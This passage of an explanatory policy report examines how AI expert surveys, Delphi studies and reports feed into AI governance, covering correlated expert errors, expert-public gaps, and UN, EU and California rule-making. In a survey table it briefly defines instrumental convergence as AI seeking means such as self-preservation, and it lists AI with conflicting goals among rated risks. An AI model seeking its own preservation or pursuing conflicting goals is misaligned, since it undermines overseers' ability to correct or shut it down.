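These combined figures also depend on the assumption that each expert brings new evidence. Lohn notes that this isn't true of two experts who have read the same articles. The problem also affects ordinary averages.

Suppose that *n* experts estimate the same quantity. Their errors all have the same variance (the average squared error), σ², and any two experts' errors have a correlation of *r*. If *r* is 0, one expert's error reveals nothing about another's. If it is 1, they all make the same error. The variance of the group's average is then:

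σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

With *m* fully independent experts, the variance would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the group is worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With a correlation of 0.1, the 272 participants in the 2026 Delphi study would be equivalent to 272 / 28.1, or about 10, independent participants. The table also shows a panel of ten and one as large as the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

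| Correlation between errors | 10 experts | 272 experts | 2,778 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 272 | 2,778 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 73 | 97 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

A panel of any size provides at most as much information as 1/*r* independent experts, where *r* is the correlation between its members. If that correlation is 0.1, recruiting another 2,500 people would add less information than one independent expert would.

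The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration. Nobody can determine the true correlation from a survey's results or confidence intervals, because the answers could show the same agreement whether the experts were all correct or all making the same mistake.

Organisers can estimate the correlation between experts' errors from forecasts whose outcomes are known. If a panel's individual forecasts typically miss by 10 percentage points and their average typically misses by 4, that average is about as accurate as the average of six independent experts' forecasts (10²/4² ≈ 6). The outcomes of questions such as extinction can't be known in time, so organisers would have to assume that the correlation is similar for those questions.

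### Where shared errors come from

A talk at Harvard University in March 2026 shows how quickly a shared source can change a group's views. Nate Soares, who heads a research institute that warns of extinction from AI, spoke for 13 minutes and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports answers from 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Of the 15 who knew little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. A survey of the 15 newcomers the next day would have collected answers that partly repeated one speaker's argument.

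Members of a professional community also come to share sources over the years. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that colleagues then reinforce the belief. They cite research by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describing AI safety as a field of "cohesive, interwoven social structures" in which people produce knowledge and build a community together. Published forecasts can also anchor later ones, so a second survey that agrees with the first may add little evidence.

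Experts' employers and funders matter too. Among experts the Pew Research Center surveyed in 2024, 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*). Company staff may know more about their employers' precautions, or they may find it uncomfortable to distrust their employers. In either case, 50 people from the same company provide far fewer than 50 independent opinions.

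Narayanan and Kapoor discuss only the biases that would make estimates too high, because they think those who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. An official who wants an accurate estimate also has to consider the biases that would make estimates too low. People who build AI for a living may be reluctant to believe that their work is dangerous, and engineers who watch current systems fail every day may all underestimate future ones.

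The formula can also help organisers decide whom to invite next. If the errors of 100 experts from one community have a correlation of 0.3, the group is worth 3.3 independent experts, and another 100 from the same community would add only 0.04. Five people from an unconnected field, with the same correlation among themselves, would add 2.3. The organisers would have to average each group separately before combining the results, because the five newcomers would have little effect on a simple average of all 105 answers.

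### What experts disagree about

Disagreement is informative if officials can find out what causes it. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast in *Why They Disagree*. The models extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI and sorted the premises behind each into current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. Two people checked the results for 30 speakers.

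Optimists and pessimists about existential risk differed mainly in their predictions and their views of cause and effect, and seldom about current facts. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable and describe today's technology in similar terms. But LeCun expects people to develop countermeasures as AI improves, as they have with earlier technologies, while Yampolskiy thinks a single failure could leave no chance to recover.

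Arguments about AI companions depended more on values and definitions. One guest cited measured reductions in loneliness among users. Another accepted the measurements but doubted that a relationship with a machine counts as the company people want, and further trials would not settle that disagreement.

Optimists and pessimists also contradicted each other far more often on existential risk than on jobs or human relationships. Koçak and colleagues compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one and asked whether one person could hold both. They found that 82% of the pairs on existential risk were incompatible, compared with 37% on jobs and 26% on human relationships. An optimist and a pessimist about jobs could therefore often both be right, for instance if one is describing total employment and the other what happens to translators.

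Podcast guests are famous and talkative, so they don't represent experts in general. The models also had to supply unstated premises for 76% of the conclusions. Speakers left values unstated more often than any other kind of premise, so someone who takes expert evidence for a parliament should ask experts about their values directly.

### How well experts know the research on safety

People who know how to build AI have not necessarily studied how it might go wrong. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI specialists, about 10% of those invited. Many had never come across basic ideas from safety research, or knew them only by name.

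| Idea | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|
| The alignment problem: making AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight: supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence: the tendency of AI with very different goals to seek the same means, such as self-preservation | 63% |

The paper's abstract wrongly states that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. That figure is the share who said they knew it well or fairly well.

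Respondents to Field's survey were split between seeing AI as a tool that people can control and seeing it as an agent that people may not be able to control. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

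The survey only modestly supports this. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. People may also have read the research because they were already worried. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship programme on AI risk that also funded the study. Field tested directly whether reading changes minds by randomly giving each respondent one of four short texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology. None had a clear effect, although five minutes of reading is a weak test.

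Each camp knew less than the other about part of the problem. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about the mathematics of machine learning. A committee that wants to know whether developers can keep control of an AI system should therefore question people from both camps about that system, and give little weight to a general opinion from anyone who has studied only one part of the problem.

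### Experts compared with the public

Pew put the same questions to 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and to 1,013 American AI experts between August and October. The adults were a random sample, weighted to match the population. The experts were authors and speakers from 21 AI conferences, and their results represent only those who replied.

| Answer | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
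| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs overall | 39% | 64% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| More worried that government will regulate too little than too much | 56% | About 60% |

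Experts and the public disagree about whether AI will be good for the country but want much the same from government. A politician can't fairly dismiss public support for regulation as ignorance when most experts share it.

Experts probably know more than the public about whether a computer can drive a truck. Whether AI will be good for the country is a different kind of question, because it depends on which gains and losses a person thinks are important and who receives them. Three-quarters of the experts expected to benefit personally from AI, which may have influenced their view of how it would affect everyone else.

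The mix of men and women among the experts also affects the overall result. Among experts, 63% of men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of women. The overall figure of 56% implies that about three-quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%, still far above the public's 17%.

These answers are more than two years old, and both groups have since seen far more capable AI. McClain and colleagues provide good evidence of how they differed in 2024, but officials who need to know what people want today should commission new surveys of both groups with the same questions.

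### Who decides what risk is acceptable

Suppose a medical AI system would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, but each year has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error that kills 100,000 people. Such errors would kill an average of 100 people a year, so the system would save a net 900 lives a year on average. Experts can check these numbers, but whether a country should accept a small chance of disaster in return for a steady benefit is a question of values.

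A country with few doctors might reasonably accept the system, while one with many might refuse it. If the error could spread across borders, the second country would have a claim to a say in the first country's decision, which is one reason for international rules.

Expert surveys sometimes ask both how large a risk is and how much risk is acceptable. The 2026 survey of American national-security practitioners, for example, asked how likely an AI-caused catastrophe is and how high a risk the respondents would accept. Their estimates draw on professional knowledge, but the limits they would accept are personal judgements. A government that uses such a survey should compare the estimates with a limit that it has set itself and can defend to voters.

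This also bears on the claim that governments shouldn't restrict people because of beliefs that others can reasonably reject. A company that wants to release a model can demand a justification for a ban, but people whom the model might harm can equally demand one for a risk they never agreed to take. They can reasonably reject the company's belief that nothing will go wrong.

### What a list of signatures can show

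Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which said that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their signatures were enough to disprove the claim that no serious researcher worries about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor strongly disagree with the statement, but they call it "admirably blunt" and prefer it to vague fears presented as exact probabilities.

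A signature count doesn't measure how likely the signatories think extinction is or what they want governments to do. People can sign whether they put the chance at 0.1% or 50%, and one signatory may want to ban larger models while another wants to fund research. The count is also a poor measure of independent support, because people can see who has signed before they decide.

Pollsters later used the sentence as a survey question, so their results include the number of people who disagreed or had no opinion, which a list of signatures does not. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compiles the results.

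| Who answered | Number | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| US voters, July 2023 | 1,001 | 70% |
| Harvard undergraduates, 2024 | 273 | About 40% |
| Audience of the Harvard talk, March 2026, before it began | 89 | 93% |
| The same audience afterwards | 89 | 96% |

The first three rows can't show a trend, because they describe different groups. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

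That audience's answers show how little agreeing with the sentence reveals about a person's estimate of the risk. Before the talk, 93% agreed with it, but only 57% put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 40% or more, so at least 36% agreed while giving a lower probability. A pollster who reuses the sentence should also ask respondents for their own estimate and for what they would accept to reduce the risk, such as a year's delay in new medical systems.

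## Turning expert findings into international rules

When a new rule resembles an expert report, lawmakers may have taken it from the report, or the rule and the report may both draw on earlier ideas. Dates can sometimes rule out influence, since a survey can't have affected a text written before it. The evidence of influence is stronger if lawmakers changed a draft soon after a report came out and gave the report as their reason, although politicians also cite experts for decisions they have already made.

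### From the UN advisory body to the Geneva dialogue

In September 2024, the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue. Governments agreed to both three days later in the Global Digital Compact, and resolution 79/325 set them up in August 2025. Neither the final report nor the UN's May 2024 poll of experts can have been the source of the idea for the panel, because the negotiators' first draft of the Compact, from April 2024, already included one. The body's interim report of December 2023 is a plausible source.

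The UN General Assembly refers to the Compact's commitment at the start of resolution 79/325 but doesn't mention the advisory body. Governments kept the two institutions but gave them less to do than the experts had proposed.

| Advisory body's proposal, 2024 | Resolution 79/325, 2025 |
|---|---|
| An annual report that identifies areas of scientific consensus | An annual report, which must not prescribe policy |
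| Quarterly digests on uses of AI for development, and special reports on new risks | Thematic briefs when the panel considers them necessary |
| A policy dialogue twice a year | A dialogue once a year, for up to two days |
| Governments voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents | Governments share "best practices and lessons learned" |
| An exchange to register AI standards and find gaps in them | Not included |

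The resolution also excludes military AI, although state use of AI in armed conflict was the second most common concern in the UN's poll. Governments can accept experts' advice on setting up an institution and still bar it from addressing a subject that worries those experts.

The Geneva dialogue in July 2026 was the first chance to see whether the panel's findings would affect governments' priorities. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers received over 1,500 written submissions during six months of consultations. Governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack computing power, skills or institutions. Most other groups put safety first.

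The outcome was an 18-page summary by the dialogue's two co-chairs, published on 8 September. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they saw views converging in four areas:

- AI's promise for development, if countries weigh it against the risks
- the gaps between countries in computing power, data and skills
- human rights, and in particular the protection of children
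- the need for governments, companies and institutions to cooperate

None of the four areas of convergence is a rule. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* describes a request for the summary to include "red lines", such as bans on social scoring and on AI that worsens biological or nuclear threats. According to IISD, UN Secretary-General António Guterres also named red lines as one of four priorities, but they are not among the areas of convergence.

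Two of the four areas match findings in the panel's report, but this is weak evidence of influence. Governments ranked capacity-building first in consultations that were largely over when the panel published its report on 1 July. Leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies had called for a safer digital space for minors two weeks earlier. The panel may have strengthened both causes, but it didn't put either on the agenda.

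The next meeting could go further. Its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold talks between governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas". Governments will use the result when they review the Compact in September 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests that the co-chairs use the panel's work to guide these talks. If governments agree on a priority they did not hold before the panel's next report, and cite the report as their reason, that will be much better evidence of the panel's influence than anything from the Geneva meeting.

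Even a common understanding would not bind anyone, and it may be vague. The first co-chairs noted that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out that including every country gives the process its legitimacy but makes it harder to agree on substance.

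### The EU's list of systemic risks

In the EU, experts themselves drafted the code of practice for the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the code sets out how. The 13 experts who led the work published a first draft in November 2024 and the final code in July 2025.

The code's list of risks became shorter during drafting. The first draft named six: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; manipulation; the use of AI to automate AI research; and large-scale discrimination. The final code requires companies that sign its safety chapter to always assess the first four. They must also look for other systemic risks, but have more freedom to decide which ones matter.

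Expert reports probably influenced this list, mainly through the people involved. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, also chaired the drafting group on technical measures against risks. The first full Safety Report came out two months after the first draft of the code, so it can't explain the original list, though the interim report of May 2024 could have contributed. Uuk and colleagues ran their August 2024 survey partly to inform the code, which includes several measures they recommended, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection. But Schuett and colleagues had found broad support for similar measures a year earlier, so the drafters could have chosen them without seeing the later survey.

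In the final code, loss of control is on the compulsory list of risks, but the drafters dropped discrimination from that list and made it optional. Surveys don't explain this choice, since respondents to the UN's poll were more concerned about discrimination than about unintended actions by AI. A likelier explanation is the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, whereas even a simple program that sorts job applications can discriminate. A survey meant to inform a law should therefore include the law's definition, or the answers may concern risks that the law doesn't cover.

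The Delphi study of 272 experts can't have influenced the code, because its first round began two months after the code came out. The code could have influenced the study, since Marta Ziosi, one of the study's 188 authors, was a vice-chair of the code's drafting group on identifying and assessing risks. If experts from the same community rank the code's four risks near the top in later surveys, that will be weak evidence that the drafters chose well.

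### California's report and law

California provides better evidence of influence, because a legislator there rewrote a bill after an expert report came out. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, and asked a group of experts for advice. The group, led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report favoured openness about safety practices, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside assessment.

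Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the vetoed bill, introduced a narrower one, SB 53, in January 2025. In July he expanded it to make large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and cited the experts' report. Newsom signed it in September. The timing, the content and Wiener's stated reason are all evidence that the report was a cause of the expansion. But Wiener might have added similar duties anyway, since the vetoed bill also required safety plans and incident reports. In that case, the report may mainly have made the law easier for the governor to sign.

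California's law is weaker on outside assessment than experts advised. Developers must describe how they use outside assessors but don't have to hire any, although third-party audits were among the most popular measures in the 2023 and 2024 surveys. Expert advice seems to have influenced which subjects the law covers more than how strict it is.

Other governments are already using parts of this work. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July 2026 meeting of AI policy specialists, where participants said that the incident-reporting rules in California's SB 53 draw on both the state's report and the International AI Safety Report. California and New York have coordinated their definitions of an AI incident. Participants also said that the Safety Report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law. The meeting's rules kept speakers anonymous, so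 readers can't ask them for their evidence. A government should compare the laws with the reports itself before relying on these claims.

The Californian law and the Delphi study define "catastrophic" differently, which matters for any country that copies the law. The law covers single incidents in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The corresponding thresholds in the Delphi study were over a million deaths and $100 billion. The study's 21.5% is therefore an estimate for a different kind of event from those a Californian-style law would cover.

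### Five questions for choosing priorities

A treaty takes years to negotiate, and governments can work on only a few at a time. They can choose which risks to address by asking five questions about each one.

| Question | Where to find an answer |
|---|---|
| Does the harm, or its cause, cross borders? | Incident records, and lawyers who know the limits of national law |
| How likely and how severe is it? | A Delphi study or forecasting panel, with a stated threshold |
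| How much would joint action reduce it? | Forecasts with and without a specific measure |
| How far do experts agree, and why do they disagree? | The spread of their answers, and their written reasons |
| Who is already dealing with it, and how well? | Officials and the agencies that would have to respond |

The first question should be whether a risk crosses borders, because a country can solve a domestic problem on its own. A national regulator can order a correction if a hospital's AI system misreads scans. But if criminals steal a model and publish it, people everywhere can download it, and no single regulator can recall the copies. Saeri and colleagues name weapons and cyberattacks, disinformation, and competitive dynamics as risks that extend beyond any one country.

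Disagreement among experts doesn't justify ignoring a risk, but it is a reason to start with measures that impose little burden and are easy to reverse, such as incident reporting, and to wait for better evidence before imposing bans.

Surveys of AI experts leave out preparedness more often than any other topic. The *United Nations Global Risk Report 2024*, released in July 2025, shows one way to include it. According to IISD, the UN asked more than 1,100 people in 136 countries which risks were most important and which multilateral institutions were least prepared for. Eleven risks were both very important and poorly prepared for, and the UN called them "global vulnerabilities". Three concerned technology: a breakdown in cybersecurity, harm from AI and other frontier technologies, and a concentration of power driven by technology. The UN put misinformation and disinformation in a separate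 political category.

An invented example shows why it is useful to ask experts about both importance and preparedness. Suppose they rate nuclear accidents 4.8 out of 5 for importance and 4.3 for preparedness, and AI-assisted fraud 4.2 for importance and 1.5 for preparedness. Nuclear accidents rank higher for importance, but countries already have inspectors, treaties and emergency plans for them, so a new agreement on fraud might prevent more harm. It might also fail, because institutions can be unprepared for a problem that nobody knows how to solve. Governments therefore still have to ask how much a measure would achieve.

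The UN's survey has limits as a guide to AI policy. It grouped AI with "frontier technologies", so a respondent could have been thinking of gene editing. Respondents came from governments, companies, civil society and universities, and many may have known little about how prepared any institution was. They considered AI and frontier technologies the most likely risk from 2025 to 2031, but that is a judgement about when the risk might occur rather than what to do about it.

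In response to the survey, the Secretary-General promised an immediate task team on misinformation and disinformation, new procedures for global shocks by December 2025, and a second survey report by December 2026. He could take all of these steps without asking governments to accept new obligations.

Experts can also rank policies directly. In 2024, the OECD published the conclusions of its Expert Group on AI Futures, which chose ten priority risks and, separately, ten policy priorities. The policies included clearer liability rules, red lines for certain uses, and action against races between developers. Separate lists help because a serious risk may have no good remedy, and one policy, such as liability, may reduce several risks. But ten policies are too many for a treaty, and governments would still have to ask the five questions about each.

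In June 2026, the OECD (2026) told the organisers of the Global Dialogue that it could already offer, among other things, a reporting framework for companies that develop advanced AI and a catalogue of more than 1,000 tools and methods for making AI safer or more trustworthy. Existing tools are relevant to preparedness because governments don't have to negotiate what they already have. But the number of tools is a poor measure of preparedness because, as the UN's scientific panel found, governments and other bodies rarely check whether such tools work.

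### Two rankings from the same study

The Delphi study can help with the second and third questions, because its experts rated each risk with and without "pragmatic" mitigations. The table shows the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 for the five risks where Saeri and colleagues state both figures. The last column shows the reduction as a share of the starting figure.

| Risk | Current practices | With mitigations | Reduction, in points | Share of risk removed |
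|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | About 10 | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 7 | 39% |
| AI with conflicting goals | About 17% | 9% | 8 | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | About 10 | 58% |

Environmental harm also has a 12% chance of catastrophe with mitigations. The largest reductions for any risk were 8 to 10 points, so mitigations lower this chance by at most 8 points.

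A government that ranks these six risks by what remains after mitigation would put dangerous capabilities, weapons and environmental harm first and competitive dynamics last. If it ranks them by how much mitigation reduces them, the clearest change is that competitive dynamics moves up to tie for first with dangerous capabilities. Small differences, such as 9 points against 10, mean little because the intervals around the starting figures are about five points either side.

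Saeri and colleagues suggest three reasons why some risks fell further than others. Experts may consider those risks easier to reduce, mitigation may already be under way, or the risks may have started higher and had further to fall. The third reason can't explain the result for competitive dynamics, which started lowest of the five in the table and fell by the largest share. The experts seem to believe that modest efforts would greatly reduce this risk.

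A treaty is well suited to reducing the risk from competitive dynamics. A company or country that slows down alone to make its systems safer falls behind its rivals, while everyone benefits from the added safety. If rivals accept the same limits and can check that the others comply, none of them loses its position. Experts expect "pragmatic" mitigations to reduce this risk greatly, which is a reason to start negotiations. But negotiators should first ask the experts about a specific agreement, because the mitigations they had in mind may not have included a treaty. Any expert who assumed that rivals would cooperate left out the hardest part, which is getting them to do so.

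A technical standard suits risks that each developer can reduce without waiting for the others, such as those from dangerous capabilities and weapons. Saeri and colleagues mention protecting a model from theft and filtering dangerous requests and answers. These measures can reduce several risks at once, since the same model might help with a cyberattack, a weapon and a disinformation campaign.

If the remaining 12% is there because nobody knows how to reduce it further, that is a reason to do more research. One panellist wrote that dangerous capabilities emerge as AI systems grow, which makes them hard to predict. Better methods of prediction might help. Risk can also remain high because people know what to do but won't do it. For power centralisation and inequality, Saeri and colleagues point to competition policy and labour protection, which national parliaments control and more laboratory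 research would not replace.

Few panellists claimed expertise in environmental harm, so it should be studied further before it becomes a priority for any of the three. A government could ask them whether the 12% reflects missing technology, such as more efficient chips, or weak limits on the energy and water that data centres use. The answer would help it choose between a research programme to develop the technology and regulation to tighten the limits.

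### Is a 10% chance over five years intolerable?

Saeri and colleagues write that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", a level at which regulators normally require action. They cite two American documents, one on dam safety and one on the risk guidelines of the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds and runs dams and flood defences.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses a simple limit for major industrial sites, which makes the comparison easy to check. It considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year, or 0.02%. A 10% chance over five years is equivalent to a yearly chance *q* for which:

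(1 − *q*)⁵ = 0.9

This gives a *q* of about 2.1% a year, or 1 in 48. That is more than 100 times the British limit, for an event that could kill 20,000 times as many people.

The comparison is imperfect because the Delphi estimates don't separate deaths from financial losses, and limits based on deaths don't apply to financial losses. But the conclusion holds even if only one-hundredth of the 10% chance is for an event that kills a million people. The chance of such an event would then be 0.1% over five years, or 1 in 5,000 a year, which is the most that Britain tolerates for an accident that kills 50.

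Saeri and colleagues also say their estimates are broadly consistent, within a factor of ten, with those on forecasting platforms. They cite a Metaculus question about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. That question has a much lower threshold for deaths, so it doesn't support estimates of a million deaths.

The forecasting panel LEAP is a better basis for the argument because it asked only about deaths. Its median expert gave a 0.3% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030. That is about 1 in 1,500 a year, more than three times the British limit for 50 deaths.

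Because there have been no AI catastrophes, the 0.3% figure shouldn't be treated as a measurement. That doesn't make the risk tolerable. When a chemical plant's owner can't estimate the chance of an explosion, regulators ask for better evidence before approving the plant. A similar rule for AI would require developers to show that their own systems stay below a stated risk limit, which an elected government would have to set.

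The British limit also applies to a single site, while the estimates cover all AI worldwide. If ten companies develop systems that could cause the catastrophe, and governments want to keep the total chance below 1 in 5,000 a year, they must hold each company to about 1 in 50,000. If national regulators each allowed 1 in 5,000, the total could exceed the shared limit even though no regulator's rules were broken. This problem is a stronger reason for an international threshold than the size of any one estimate.

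### How people misuse expert findings

The most common mistake is quoting a figure without its conditions. "Experts see a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from AI's dangerous capabilities" leaves out the period, the threshold for catastrophe, the assumption that current practices continue, and who answered. A correct version fits in one sentence: "In late 2025, specialists who rated the risk gave an average 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities will cause over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm by 2030, if current practices continue." If this is too long for a speech, officials can use the figure in a briefing paper instead.

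Some people cite experts' agreement about a problem as if the experts had also agreed on a remedy. Saeri and colleagues come close to doing this. They conclude that reducing the risks requires regulation, liability, mandatory insurance and similar instruments, and that the experts judged "sensible regulations" could reduce the worst risks. But they did not ask the experts which mitigations would work. Some panellists called for regulation in their comments, and many may agree with the conclusion, but the ratings don't show how many. A legislator can cite the study for the size of the risks but needs other evidence to support a particular law.

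Officials can also exaggerate what a research review has done. When the UN's scientific panel released its report, Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, called its findings on unequal benefits "independently verified", according to UN News' *‘The science is here’*. The panel reviewed the studies but didn't replicate them, so if a study of jobs in one country contains an error, 40 experts who cite it may repeat the error.

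A subtler misuse is to pick whichever survey suits the argument. Suppose ten equally good surveys estimate a risk that is really 10%, and chance errors typically move each result by three percentage points. On average, the highest result will be about 14.6% and the lowest about 5.4%. A campaigner and a lobbyist could each quote a survey accurately and still differ by a factor of nearly three. Real surveys also differ in their wording and thresholds, so the gap can be much wider.

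A ministry can avoid citing surveys selectively by writing down, before it searches, the outcome, threshold and period it needs and the standards a survey must meet. It should then list every survey that qualifies, including those that weaken its case. If none matches the law it is drafting, it should say so and commission a new one.

### Whether scares and lobbying matter more

Sceptics argue that this care is wasted, because governments respond to disasters and to companies, not to surveys. Some evidence supports them. Most of the foreign-policy experts in the Council on Foreign Relations survey saw a serious AI accident as the most likely trigger for change. Companies also have access that survey organisers lack. At the June 2026 G7 summit, executives from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind discussed regulation with national leaders over a working lunch. In July,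 the UN's telecommunications agency helped launch a commission of about 44 members that includes heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft.

Access doesn't prove influence, and rules can weaken for other reasons. Many companies wanted the EU's 16-month delay to its requirements for high-risk AI systems, but late technical standards also contributed to it. Still, no survey described in this section recommended a delay.

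Events can also move faster than expert surveys. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that created a voluntary scheme to give the government early access to powerful models and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Ten days later, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. A three-round Delphi study takes months, so its organisers could not have advised on either decision unless they had asked the right question long before.

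California's experience supports part of the sceptics' case. Large AI companies opposed SB 1047, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. But he also asked experts for an alternative, and a year later the companies faced a state law with several of the measures the experts had favoured. The law's strictness probably owes more to lobbying, and its contents more to the expert report.

A public scare can also lead lawmakers to adopt rules that experts have already proposed. In the early 1960s, the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mainly in Europe. The scare prompted the US Congress to pass a stalled drug bill in 1962. The new law required manufacturers to prove that their drugs work, although the problem with thalidomide was its safety. Doctors and pharmacologists had influenced the bill by arguing for this requirement in earlier congressional hearings.

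Experts who want to influence AI rules should finish much of the work before an incident happens. For example, they could draft a rule on stolen models, with a threshold, an estimate of how much the rule would reduce the risk, and a note of who disagrees. That draft would be far more useful in the week after a theft than a new survey six months later.

Governments could also make the influence of expert evidence easier to measure. Before a survey or report comes out, a ministry could publish its own ranking of AI risks and the measures it plans to take. If it later changes them and explains why, outsiders can see what the evidence contributed. They can also see whether the changes came only after a scandal or a meeting with a company.
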